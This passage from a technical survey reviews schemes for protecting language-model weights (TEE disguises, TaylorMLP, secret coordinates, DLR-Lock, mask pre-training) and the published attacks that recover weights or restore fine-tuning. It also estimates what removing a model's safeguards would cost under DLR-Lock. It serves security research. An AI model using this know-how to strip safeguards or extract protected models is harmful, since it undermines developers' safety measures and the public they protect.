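The team built a version from a hardware security module, a device that companies use to guard keys. They report very small overheads and call it the first practical demonstration of iO. They obfuscated C-17, a standard test circuit with five inputs, two outputs and six gates. Anyone can learn everything it computes by querying it on all 32 possible inputs. The language model above needs almost 700 billion times as many gates for a single token.

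### Disguised weights on an ordinary GPU

A large network runs at a useful speed only if the GPU does most of the multiplication. Many TEEs on phones and PCs can't use a GPU securely, and running a whole network inside a TEE can make it about 50 times slower. Researchers therefore give the GPU disguised weights and use the TEE to correct the results.

The mail filter from the first section has the rows (1, 1) for "ordinary" and (2, 0) for "spam". The developer could multiply the first row by 3 and the second by 5, then swap them, so that the GPU holds (10, 0) and (3, 3). For the message (1, 2), the GPU returns 10 and 9. The TEE divides these by 5 and 3, respectively, and swaps the results back, which gives the correct scores, 3 for "ordinary" and 2 for "spam". In a large network, these corrections take far less work than the multiplications.

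### NNSplitter

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) disguises only a tiny fraction of the weights. An automated search finds weights that strongly affect the network's answers and changes them to values that make the answers worse but still look normal. The user can read the whole altered network. The TEE keeps the positions of the altered weights and a single number close enough to all their original values to replace them.

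The researchers altered 275 of the 11.17 million weights in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test with ten kinds of image, fell from 93.07% to 10%, the same as guessing. With the TEE's corrections, accuracy returned to 93.07%. Altering 275 randomly chosen weights reduced accuracy only to about 91%. The TEE has to store fewer than 300 numbers, though the paper measures efficiency by storage, not running time.

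Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested two ways of repairing a stolen network. Limiting extreme weights never raised accuracy to 50%. Fine-tuning another network, VGG-11, on a tenth of its original training data raised its accuracy from 10.78% to 48.75%, compared with 92.39% before the alteration. In these tests, the attacker had no similar public model to compare with the stolen one.

### MirageNet

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) disguises convolution layers, which slide small grids of weights called kernels across an image. It splits each kernel into a remainder and a secret mixture of shared kernels. The filter's spam row, (2, 0), could become the remainder (0, −1) plus half of the shared row (4, 2). For the message (1, 2), the GPU would return −2 and 8, and the TEE, which holds the secret factor of one half, would compute the correct score, −2 + 4 = 2.

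The GPU holds the remainders, the shared kernels and some decoys, all in shuffled order, and receives inputs masked with noise. The TEE keeps the mixing amounts, the correct order and the information needed to remove the noise. In tests on four image networks and three datasets, accuracy didn't change. Throughput averaged about 71% of the baseline, compared with 56% for the earlier scheme GroupCover.

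The attackers in these tests could use public models, try to spot the decoys, and fine-tune with up to 10% of the training data. Their copies were on average 0.56 times as accurate as copies made from a black box, while copies of an unprotected network were 2.6 times as accurate as the black-box copies. The attackers did worse than with a black box because the disguised weights misled this particular attack. The protection is still no stronger than a black box, since an attacker can always ignore the weights and use only the model's answers.

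The paper also seems unfinished, since its abstract still has a note to "replace with the concrete value" next to the claimed 16% reduction in overhead. Zheng and colleagues leave attention layers, which language models depend on, to future work.

### Can an attacker rebuild the hidden part?

Commercial models are often fine-tuned versions of public ones. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the public model already gives an attacker a good approximation of the disguised weights. If the attacker can rebuild the exact weights, they have an ordinary model that anyone can fine-tune.

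Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of this problem in *No Privacy Left Outside*. The five schemes they tested protected the last layer, the first four layers, the largest 1% of weights, a random fifth of the layers, or the non-linear steps with the other layers disguised. The attacker had public models and could query the protected model on less than 1% as many examples as its training set contained. The resulting copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made when the TEE held the whole network. With no protection, copies were 4.24 times as accurate.

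Protecting more of the network could help, but the amount needed varied with the model and the data. Zhang and colleagues proposed choosing the private parts before training. The developer adds small private parts to a public model, trains only those parts, and keeps them all in the TEE. In their tests, this was as secure as protecting the whole network and used a tenth of the computation of earlier partial schemes. But it protects only what the developer added, so anyone can still fine-tune the public model.

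Newer disguises have also failed. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested five schemes on models including BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. The copies they made of the disguised models were 1.67 times as accurate as black-box copies, compared with 1.70 times for copies of unprotected models. They proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which ran 2.83 times faster than keeping the whole model in the TEE. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reported breaking ArrowCloak.

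In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (September 2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues tested five schemes, including ArrowCloak and NNSplitter, on four models. The largest was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The attacker had the public base model and 1% of the training data for each task.

| Protection | Average accuracy of the attacker's copy |
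|---|---|
| None | 91.1% |
| NNSplitter | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| Whole model in the TEE | 62.5% |

All five disguises therefore gave almost no protection in this setting. Zhou, Li and colleagues designed a new disguise that reduced the average to 62.2%, but they tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim it would resist others. The tasks were classifying text and images, so the results don't show how well a copied model would write.

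### Large language models

Nobody has shown a guarantee like HOP's for a large language model that runs mostly on an unprotected GPU. Researchers have built faster schemes without such a guarantee. LoRO, one of the schemes in the table, disguises a table of weights W₀ by adding BA, the product of two thin tables, much as a LoRA add-on does. For an input x, the GPU computes (W₀ + BA)x, and the TEE subtracts BAx. *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a delay 1.49 times that of an unprotected model, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE. In the paper's own tests, copies were slightly less accurate than black-box copies, but the 2026 attack recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

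A developer who trains a model from scratch and never publishes any version of it would avoid attacks that need a public base model. However, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that breaks a common type of design without using a public base model. To save time, the TEE in these designs makes its masks from a small stock of noise prepared in advance. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of a protected Llama-3-8B in about six minutes, and the paper reports that it also works on models with 405 billion weights. The attack works even if the TEE itself is perfectly secure, so more secure hardware wouldn't fix the problem.

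Saini and colleagues also bypassed the checks that two schemes, Soter and TSQP, use to detect a GPU that returns false results. In a run-only release the user controls the GPU, so if the TEE can't detect altered results, the user may be able to change the model's behaviour without recovering its weights.

Some newer work protects less of the model. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model whose private training is all in LoRA add-ons, and keeps only the most sensitive add-ons in the TEE to reduce delays. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) still aims to protect a language model's weights by disguising them. It describes existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and presents its own as both secure and fast. No independent attack on SLIM seems to have been published, but ArrowCloak also looked secure until other researchers tested it.

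## Publishing the weights in disguised form: TaylorMLP and secret coordinates

The disguised weights in the previous section were useless without a TEE to correct the results. Two other proposals need no special hardware. In both, the developer rewrites the weights and publishes all of them, relying on the rewriting to stop people from modifying the model. Both run far faster than an encrypted or obfuscated model, but neither makes a run-only release possible. Researchers broke the first, TaylorMLP, with at most 22 cents' worth of computing time. The second, secret coordinates, obstructs only certain kinds of edit.

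### Many sets of weights, one function

A developer can rewrite a model's weights without changing its answers because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, a two-layer linear network multiplies an input x by a table A, then multiplies the result by a table B, giving BAx. The intermediate result, Ax, is the hidden layer. If R is a rotation and Rᵀ the reverse rotation, the developer can publish A′ = RA and B′ = BRᵀ instead of A and B. The rotations cancel, so B′A′ = BRᵀRA = BA.

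The mail filter from the first section can serve as B, with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 0). Suppose A simply passes on the number of links and exclamation marks. One possible rotation gives these tables:

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) |
| Second layer | (1, 1) and (2, 0) | (−0.2, 1.4) and (1.2, 1.6) |
| Hidden layer for the message (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
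| Scores | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |

Every number in the tables has changed, but the scores are the same for this message and all others.

Most networks have a non-linear step between layers, which limits the choice. If the filter applied ReLU to its hidden layer, the −1 in the rotated version would become 0 and the scores would be 2.8 and 3.2. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the changes that different kinds of layer allow. With ReLU, a developer can reorder the hidden units, or multiply the weights going into a unit by a positive number and divide those coming out by the same number. Reordering alone gives more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ versions of a layer with 4,096 units. Attention layers, the parts of a language model that combine information from different tokens, allow more freedom because some of their tables are multiplied together directly, as A and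 B are.

### TaylorMLP

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing some of a language model's weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series. A Taylor series approximates a smooth curve near a chosen point, using the curve's height, slope, curvature and so on there. Near 100, for example, the square root of x is roughly 10 + 0.05(x − 100) − 0.000125(x − 100)². For x = 102 this gives 10.0995, which is correct to four decimal places. Someone with the three coefficients can calculate it without knowing how to take a square root.

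Their method, TaylorMLP, applies this to a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Such a layer multiplies its input by one table, adds an offset to each result, passes the sums through a smooth curve, and multiplies what comes out by a second table. The developer expands the curve around a typical value z₀ and multiplies the coefficients by the weights in the second table. The user receives only these products, Θ, and computes each output as

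yᵢ ≈ Σₙ ⟨Θᵢ,ₙ, (z − z₀)ⁿ⟩,

where z is the result of the first multiplication, n runs from 0 to a limit N, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The offsets and the protected part of the second table do not appear in the released file.

A higher N gives a better approximation but takes longer. Wang and colleagues measured both effects on Llama-3-8B, averaging its accuracy over four tests:

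| Version | Seconds per token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.031 | 44.0% |
| N = 0 | 0.036 | 20.7% |
| N = 2 | 0.068 | 43.4% |
| N = 4 | 0.134 | 44.0% |
| N = 8 | 0.324 | 44.1% |

TaylorMLP's developers presented the delay as an advantage. Anyone could try the model on private data, but it would be too slow for large-scale unauthorised use, and serious customers would sign a contract to get the original weights. The method also makes the file larger. With N = 4, it publishes five numbers for each protected weight, which would add about 5 billion numbers to an 8-billion-parameter model.

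### What the first tests left out

Wang and colleagues claimed that nobody could feasibly work out the original weights from the published coefficients. They also claimed that TaylorMLP blocks LoRA fine-tuning, because LoRA needs the original weights.

The second claim was doubtful from the start, because a LoRA add-on can be attached to a disguised layer as well as to an ordinary one. TaylorMLP also protected only 1.31 billion of Llama-3-8B's weights, about 16%, and left the rest readable.

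Their experiments tested a weaker attacker, who replaced the protected part with random numbers and tried to retrain it. With the language model Mistral-7B, this attacker used the training data for four tests and reached an average accuracy of 7.8%, compared with 46.1% for the original. In another experiment, the attacker tried to restore Llama-3-8B by distillation, and the model's perplexity rose from 12.72 to over 250. Relearning a billion weights from little data is evidently hard. But the experiments did not test a user who kept the coefficients and trained other parts of the model, or one who tried to calculate the weights from the coefficients.

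### Defining a secure release

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, argued that TaylorMLP's claims were hard to judge because nobody had said exactly what "secure" meant. They described a release scheme as five procedures: training the model, running it, generating keys if the scheme uses any, converting the weights for release, and running the released version. The scheme is correct if both versions give practically the same answers. They then defined three kinds of security, each as a game that an efficient attacker should almost never win, or in the last case should win hardly more often than by guessing:

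- In the weight-recovery game, the attacker gets the released version and has to produce weights close to the originals.
- In the efficient-inference game, the attacker has to get the model's answer to a prompt with less computation than the released version needs.
- In the indistinguishability game, the attacker sees two different sets of weights trained on the same data, plus a released version of one of them, and has to say which one it came from.

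Someone who can recover the weights can also win the other two games, by running the weights at full speed in one and comparing them with the two candidates in the other. Preventing weight recovery is therefore the weakest of the three guarantees. Yang and colleagues consider it too weak to be useful in practice, but a scheme that fails to provide it is insecure.

An attacker can win the indistinguishability game if the two original models give different answers to some prompt. The attacker runs that prompt through both models and the released version, and sees which answer matches. So a correct scheme could be secure in this game only when the two models behave alike. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) avoids this problem because its definition compares only programs that compute the same function.

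Sakamoto and colleagues define a locked model partly by how hard it is to fine-tune, which none of the three games tests. The locked model must perform almost as well as the original, and adapting it to any new task must take at least κ times as many GPU-hours as adapting the original, whichever method the attacker uses. The attacker may know exactly how the lock works, as Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography requires. The definition counts only the GPU-hours for a single adaptation, but Sakamoto and colleagues point out that one attacker could recover an unlocked model and share it, so that others wouldn't have to repeat the work.

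### TaylorMLP's weights recovered

Yang and colleagues applied TaylorMLP to six language models and showed that an attacker with only the released files could calculate the hidden weights. They counted a weight as recovered if it was within 1% of its original value.

| Model | Protected weights | Share recovered | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 28 million | 99.99% | 20 seconds | $0.01 |
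| OPT-1.3B | 403 million | 99.76% | 1.9 minutes | $0.05 |
| OPT-2.7B | 839 million | 99.82% | 3.1 minutes | $0.07 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.1 billion | 99.88% | 7 minutes | $0.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.4 billion | 100% | 5.3 minutes | $0.13 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.8 billion | 100% | 9.5 minutes | $0.22 |

The attack ran on an ordinary computer without a GPU and needed no training data. The attacked models were not the ones Wang and colleagues used, but the attack's running time grows only in proportion to the number of weights and coefficients, so a larger model would not be much safer.

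An attacker who recovers the weights has an almost exact copy of the original model. The copy runs at full speed, without the deliberate delay, and is as easy to fine-tune as any published model.

Yang and colleagues say the flaw went unnoticed because of a lack of formal definitions and proofs. They recommend that future schemes have precisely stated goals, base their security on a well-studied hard problem, and undergo serious attempts to break them before anyone relies on them.

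### Secret coordinates

*Secret Coordinates* (Choi, 2026), a student's report for an MIT course, has the more modest aim of making simple edits difficult for anyone without a secret key. The developer uses the key to choose one of the many equivalent sets of weights. Users can still read working weights and see everything the model does.

Suppose the owner of the rotated mail filter wants it to count links double and ignore exclamation marks. In the original version, this takes two multipliers, 2 for the first hidden number and 0 for the second. The message (1, 2) then gets scores of 2 and 4, which makes it spam. In the rotated version, neither hidden number stands for links or exclamation marks, so the same edit has to mix them using a full table of multipliers, with the rows (0.72, 0.96) and (0.96, 1.28).

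Someone limited to one multiplier per hidden number can't reproduce this table. The closest they can get is its diagonal, 0.72 and 1.28. With those multipliers, the message gets scores of about 3.7 and 3.2, so the filter still classifies it as ordinary. Some real fine-tuning methods use multipliers like these, including IA3, which therefore trains very few numbers.

Choi defines security with an edit-forgery game. A challenger picks a model and a secret key, publishes the rewritten weights, and sets an editing task. An authorised editor uses the key to make the edit in the original coordinates. The attacker doesn't have the key, may use only a specified type of edit, and has a limited amount of some resource, such as trainable weights, examples or training steps. The attacker wins if the edited model scores above a threshold on the task. The scheme's strength is the minimum amount of that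 resource needed for a successful edit without the key, divided by the minimum needed with it.

The result depends on the attacker's skill. Choi distinguishes attackers who run standard tools without noticing the disguise, those who know about it and switch to more powerful edits, and those who try to work out the key, for instance by comparing the weights with a related public model.

### How much of an edit gets through

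Choi's main theorem concerns the first group. Let d be the number of hidden units and let R be a random rotation. The intended edit is a list of changes s₁ to s_d, one for each hidden unit's multiplier, which add up to zero. In the example they are +1 and −1. The theorem states that the best edit of the same type in the published coordinates captures, on average, a fraction

2/(d + 2)

of the intended edit. "Captures" refers to squared size, so an edit that captures everything leaves no squared error, and one that captures nothing leaves all of it.

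After the rotation, the intended edit is a full table of d × d numbers, and the best the attacker can do is copy its diagonal. Each diagonal entry is a weighted average of the original changes, s₁x₁² + … + s_d x_d², where x is a random direction of length 1. The average of x₁⁴ is 3/(d(d + 2)), and the average of x₁²x₂² is a third of that. Because the changes add up to zero, the products sᵢsⱼ over all i ≠ j add up to minus the sum of the squares. The average square of a diagonal entry is therefore (3 − 1)/(d(d + 2)) times the squared size of the whole edit, so the d entries together hold 2/(d + 2) of that squared size on average.

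With two hidden units, half of the intended edit gets through on average, although the rotation in the example lets only about 8% through. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B represent each token with 4,096 numbers, so d = 4,096 and the average fraction is 2/4,098, or about 0.05%.

The changes must add up to zero because a rotation can't hide an edit that multiplies every hidden number by the same amount. This condition matters little for specific edits. If the edit changes a single hidden unit, the average fraction is still only 3/(d + 2), or 0.07%.

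Choi also considers edits confined to separate blocks, such as the parallel heads of an attention layer. If the rotation mixes H equal blocks thoroughly, a block-by-block edit in the published coordinates captures about 1/H of the target, or 3% with 32 blocks.

These results are for linear models, and it is unclear how far they carry over to a language model. In a layer with ReLU, a developer can only reorder and rescale the hidden units, and an edit with one multiplier per unit keeps that form after either change. Choi also warns that real attention layers don't generally allow arbitrary mixing between heads. The report's numerical checks use random rotations of small mathematical models, and it leaves tests on real transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, for future work.

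### Why ordinary fine-tuning still works

A change of coordinates does not affect an edit's rank, and Choi considers this the central limit. The rank of a table is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. LoRA add-ons are small because their updates have low rank. If an update is UVᵀ, changing coordinates with invertible tables P and Q turns it into P(UVᵀ)Q⁻¹ = (PU)(VᵀQ⁻¹), which is still a tall table times a wide one, and PU has the same number of columns as U.

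The single training step in the first section changed the filter by the column (−0.2, 0.2) times the row (1, 2), and the scores for the message (1, 2) went from 3 and 2 to the desired 2 and 3. If someone trains the second layer of the rotated filter on the same message with the same step size, the step changes that layer by the column (−0.2, 0.2) times the row (−1, 2), and the scores again become exactly 2 and 3. The person doing the training doesn't need the key, or even need to know that the developer rotated anything.

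An edit made without the key can be much larger than one made with it and still be small in practice. An authorised editor can adjust ten of 4,096 hidden units by changing ten numbers. Someone without the key needs a rank-ten add-on of about 2 × 4,096 × 10 = 81,920 numbers. That is 8,192 times as many, but it would fit in a file of about 160 kilobytes.

Keeping the original weights secret is not enough for a run-only release, as the rotated filter also shows. The two published tables fit any rotation equally well, so a user can't tell from them alone which version the developer started with, but can still fine-tune the published version. Choi lists full fine-tuning, sufficiently large add-ons, distillation and leaked keys among the attacks that secret coordinates do not prevent.

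### Rewriting the weights to slow training down

Some changes of coordinates do affect training. The developer can stretch the hidden layer enormously in some directions, instead of rotating it, and undo the stretching in the next layer. The model's answers stay the same, but the gradients become so unbalanced that a step size that suits one direction is far too large for another. Choi found in small experiments that this made standard training much less effective for the same number of steps.

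Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tried a similar idea on large models. Their method, SpecDef, stretches a few directions in selected layers and adds layers that compensate. Preparing ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds. Scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point at most, even when the stretching factor was a billion. The researchers then tried to retrain Llama-3.1-8B on biological knowledge that an earlier procedure had suppressed. With a factor of 10,000, every attempt that used AdamW, a standard training algorithm, at least doubled the model's perplexity. With Muon, a newer algorithm, some attempts avoided this at a factor of 10,000, but none did at 100,000.

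But these attackers didn't try to undo the stretching. Rosati and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of methods that slow training in this way, an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training, but the model grows in proportion to how much of the slowdown they remove. They therefore recommend SpecDef against accidental misuse, and claim only limited security against determined attackers. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that rewriting the weights can also speed training up, so a model's apparent resistance to fine-tuning may depend on which of its equivalent sets of weights is tested.

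Sakamoto and colleagues are more dismissive of disguises that leave the model's function exactly unchanged. The known ones follow simple patterns, such as scaling, reordering and invertible changes of coordinates, and an informed attacker can detect and reverse them with negligible effort. They instead change the model's architecture so that training it takes much more memory than running it.

### Cheap because they hide little

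Rotating a hidden layer doesn't slow the model down, since the new tables are the same size as the old ones. TaylorMLP is designed to slow the model down, and it made Llama-3-8B 4 to 10 times slower. Homomorphic encryption makes a model of that size roughly 10,000 times slower, and nobody can yet cryptographically obfuscate one.

Most of that difference comes from how much each method hides. An encrypted or obfuscated model must hide every intermediate result that would help an attacker, while a rotated model hides only which of many equivalent sets of weights the developer trained. The published weights still form an ordinary network with useful gradients.

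## Networks built to be cheap to run and costly to train

Some developers leave every weight readable but build the network so that training it takes much more memory and time than running it. The most developed example is DLR-Lock, which Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple published in May 2026. In their tests, it made language models roughly 15 to 190 times slower to fine-tune. But an attacker can convert a locked model back into an ordinary one, and in tests on a small model this took only slightly more computation than locking it.

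### What training needs that running doesn't

A computer running a network can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, so it needs memory for only one or two outputs at a time. In training, the gradient for each weight depends on the input that the weight multiplies, as in the mail filter. In a deep network that input is the previous layer's output, so the computer has to store every layer's output until the backward pass, which calculates the gradients from the last layer to the first. Each extra layer therefore adds to the memory that training needs.

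Training also takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, compared with two for running. It works badly when gradients are very unbalanced, as they are in the stretched layers in the previous section.

### MimosaNet and SOPHON

Early methods focused on the gradients. *MIMOSANET* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) splits some hidden units in two and adds others whose effects cancel out, to stop thieves from disguising a stolen network by altering its weights slightly. Suppose the mail filter had two extra units, one that adds 1,000 to the spam score and one that subtracts 1,000. The scores would stay the same, but a 1% change to one of the new weights would shift the score by 10.

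Szentannai and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Random changes of 5% to the weights lowered the original network's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Changes of less than 1% lowered the altered network's accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing, and further training also ruined it. They found the altered layers hard to distill one by one, but anyone can still distill the whole network because its answers are unchanged.

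The survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025) credits *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) with formally posing the problem of a model that resists fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues simulated 50 steps of fine-tuning on a forbidden task, then adjusted the original weights so that the simulated fine-tuning worked less well. They repeated this many times, training the model on its proper task in between so that it kept its abilities. The developer has to know in advance which tasks to forbid.

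The main test used CIFAR-10, the image test with ten categories, as the forbidden task. After 20 passes through the training data, a protected classifier reached 15.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for an unprotected one and 62.7% for one trained from scratch. That result used one standard training algorithm. With two other algorithms and 30 more passes, the protected classifier reached 75.6% and 78.8%. Deng and colleagues stress how much longer this took, but the attacker needed only more training time and ordinary software.

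Sakamoto and colleagues see a general problem with training a network to resist training, because the developer has to find that network using the same methods it is supposed to defeat. They tried such training on a small network, using simple stand-ins for how hard it was to train. They tested 29 different balances between making the network harder to train and preserving its answers, and none achieved both. Rescaling the layers does, but it is one of the easily reversed disguises from the previous section.

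### How DLR-Lock works

DLR-Lock, short for deep low-rank residual locking, exploits the memory that training needs. It replaces the MLP layers of a finished language model and leaves the attention layers alone. In Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion weights, each MLP layer has three tables of 1,024 by 3,072 numbers, or 9.4 million weights. DLR-Lock replaces it with a chain of 141 thin layers that have about the same number of weights in total. Each thin layer computes

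hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢUᵢσ(Vᵢ norm(hᵢ)).

Here hᵢ is the list of 1,024 numbers that represents a token at that point. The norm step rescales the list to a standard size, V condenses it to 32 numbers, σ applies a smooth function, and U expands the result back to 1,024 numbers. The layer multiplies these by a learned number α and adds them to the original list.

The computer can overwrite h at every layer when it runs the model, but during training it has to keep every version, because the gradient of the norm step depends on that step's input. Freezing the thin layers and training only other parts of the model doesn't avoid this. Each training step in the tests covered 8,192 tokens. With 28 blocks, 141 layers per block and 1,024 numbers per token in each layer, that comes to 33 billion numbers, or 66 gigabytes. The model's other data took the total past the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 GPU.

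Gradient checkpointing, a standard technique, gets around the memory limit by discarding most intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. With it, the locked model used 31.8 gigabytes, less than the 37.6 the original model used without it. The recalculation adds about a third to the arithmetic of training, so in practice the extra layers mainly make the attacker's training slower.

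The table gives times for Qwen3-0.6B on one H100, again with 8,192 tokens:

| | Original | Locked | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, ordinary code | 60 ms | 694 ms | 11.6× |
| Training step, ordinary code | 221 ms | 5,330 ms | 24.1× |
| Running, optimised code | 53 ms | 105 ms | 2.0× |
| Training step, optimised code | 190 ms | 998 ms | 5.3× |

Optimisation speeds up running the model more than training it because, when running the model, a GPU can keep h in its fast on-chip memory from one layer to the next. In training, it has to write every version of h to slower memory and read it back. However, Apple wrote special code for running the model but used only general-purpose tools to speed up training. An attacker who wrote special training code might do better than 5.3, although Sakamoto and colleagues argue that training could never speed up as much as running.

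### What the locked model loses

The developer first trains each chain separately to reproduce the output of the MLP layer it replaces. Small errors then build up across the blocks. In Qwen3-0.6B, they raised perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 21.5 to 182. The developer then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions. This training lowered perplexity to 23.4, and running it three times as long brought perplexity back to 21.5.

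Larger models lost more on MMLU, a test of exam questions. HellaSwag tests common sense:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, locked | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.3% | 36.8% | 47.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4% | 48.5% | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% | 58.1% | 74.9% | 70.1% |

The locked 8B model did only slightly better on MMLU than the unlocked 1.7B model. Sakamoto and colleagues blame this on using the same amount of second-stage data for every size and on not having Qwen3's original training data. To remove the second problem, they trained three models of their own and locked them with the same training data. No accuracy score fell by more than 2.9 points. But these models had scored about 25% on MMLU before locking, the same as guessing, so MMLU could not measure any loss from locking. It is still unclear whether a developer can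 lock a capable model without making it noticeably worse.

The slowdown in ordinary use shrinks as the prompt gets longer. With optimised code, the locked 8B model took 5.9 times as long as the original to read a prompt of 128 tokens, 3.5 times as long for 1,024 tokens, and 1.2 times as long for 32,768. This is because attention, which DLR-Lock doesn't change, takes up more of the time on long prompts. The slowdown in writing an answer is probably closer to that for short prompts, because the model processes one token at a time. Someone chatting with a run-only copy on their own computer would therefore notice the slowdown more than a company that processes long documents in bulk.

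### How much harder is fine-tuning?

DLR-Lock slows each training step and also makes each step less effective. In fine-tuning on WikiText, the locked Qwen3-0.6B needed 4.8 times as much data to reach its best result as the original needed to match it. For Qwen3-1.7B, the ratio was 10. Neither locked model reached the original's best result. In ordinary code, the total time was 109 times as long for the smaller locked model and 189 times as long for the larger.

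Slow code accounts for part of these factors, so they overstate the difference. With the optimised times in the first table, the factor for Qwen3-0.6B would be roughly 25 (4.8 × 5.3).

The obstacle also varies with the task. The next table covers the models that Sakamoto and colleagues trained themselves, and its times are for ordinary code. "Extra data" is how much more data the locked model needed to reach the same result.

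| Fine-tuning task | Extra data, 0.6B | Extra data, 8B | Extra time, 0.6B | Extra time, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia text | 2.5× | 2.4× | 62× | 40× |
| Following instructions | 5.2× | 1.5× | 47× | 17× |
| Harmful answers | 3.2× | 1.9× | 39× | 17× |
| Computer code | 1.5× | 1.6× | 40× | 27× |
| Judging sentiment | about the same | about the same | 29× | 15× |

For instructions and harmful answers, the times are measured at each model's own best point, and the locked model's best was slightly worse. The harmful-answers test measured how well the models predicted such answers, not how harmful their own replies became.

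If removing a model's safeguards normally costs $20, a 17- to 39-fold slowdown raises the price to between $340 and $780. That might deter a curious user but would hardly deter an organisation. A hospital that wants to fine-tune the model for medical notes would face the same kind of slowdown, because DLR-Lock slows fine-tuning regardless of its purpose.

The researchers locked one model with a single layer and with chains of 2 to 142 layers. All the versions resisted fine-tuning about equally for a given amount of data, so the depth of the chains does not explain why the steps are less productive. Extra layers only made each step slower. The researchers attribute the lower productivity to a mismatch between the new layers and the usual fine-tuning methods.

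### Attackers who know about the lock

Sakamoto and colleagues also tested attackers who know exactly how DLR-Lock works. One attacker trained LoRA add-ons for the attention layers, which DLR-Lock leaves unchanged. This was faster than fine-tuning the whole locked model but gave a worse result. The gradients still had to pass through all the thin layers.

A more serious attack reverses the locking by distilling each chain back into an ordinary MLP layer. For Qwen3-0.6B, this took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 6.3 × 10¹⁸ for the locking itself, and was about fifty times as much computation as one ordinary fine-tuning run. Someone who wants a single fine-tuned model would do better to fine-tune the locked model directly, but the conversion is worthwhile if many people share the result.

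The converted model was still improving when the tests ended. The attack worked less well without the data the developer had used for locking. After four times as much computation, perplexity was 15.2 with the developer's data and 15.7 or 16.1 with other text from the web.

The researchers estimate that the conversion takes about a fifth as much compute as training a model of this size from scratch. The estimate assumes an efficient training run of a standard length, but developers usually train small models for much longer. The researchers' own 0.6B model was trained on 140 billion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, so a conversion using the estimated amount of compute would be 1.5% of its training. At the optimised speeds above, the main stage of the conversion, 300,000 steps of about 0.3 seconds each, would take one H100 about a day. A larger model would take much longer to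 convert, but it would also have taken much more compute to train.

Nobody outside Apple seems to have published an attack on DLR-Lock, so these results are probably not the best an attacker could do.

### Private Mask Pre-Training

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a model hard to fine-tune from the start of its training. In this method, Private Mask Pre-Training, the developer uses a short trial run to find the 70% of weights with the largest gradients, then trains only those. The other 30% keep their random starting values, although the model still uses them in its calculations. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps secret the mask, the record of which ones it trained.

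An authorised user receives the mask and changes only the trained weights. Anyone else changes all the weights, including the random values that the trained ones have adapted to. Wang and colleagues argue that this disrupts the model, but their proof has a gap. A training step has one effect that grows in proportion to the step's size and may help or hurt the model, and another that grows with the square of the step's size and hurts it. They conclude that small steps do harm, but for small steps the first effect is normally larger.

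The method made unauthorised fine-tuning less effective in experiments on GPT-2 and a 1.1-billion-weight model with the same design as TinyLlama. Without the method, full fine-tuning raised the second model's average over nine scores from 38% to 69%. With it, fine-tuning without the mask raised the average from 42% to 60%. Unauthorised users therefore still got more than half the usual improvement, even though the model is described as non-fine-tunable.

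Authorised fine-tuning did at least as well as unauthorised fine-tuning on every task, with the largest differences on grammar, paraphrase and logical inference. But the mask only partly made up for the damage, so the protection also worsens results for authorised users.

The models in these tests were very weak. They were trained on about 164 million tokens, compared with 140 billion for Apple's. On a sentiment test with two possible answers, the larger model scored 50.7% without the method and 50.8% with it, about the same as guessing. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell from such scores whether the method harms a model's abilities.

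They also suspect that an attacker could work out the mask from other clues, such as the size of the weights. Wang and colleagues considered only an attacker who looks at gradients and doesn't know how many weights the mask covers or how masking affects them. Their fine-tuning tests used standard recipes with different learning rates (step sizes) and training lengths. The method has therefore not been shown to resist an attacker who knows how it works and tries to get around it.

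### The price of a substitute

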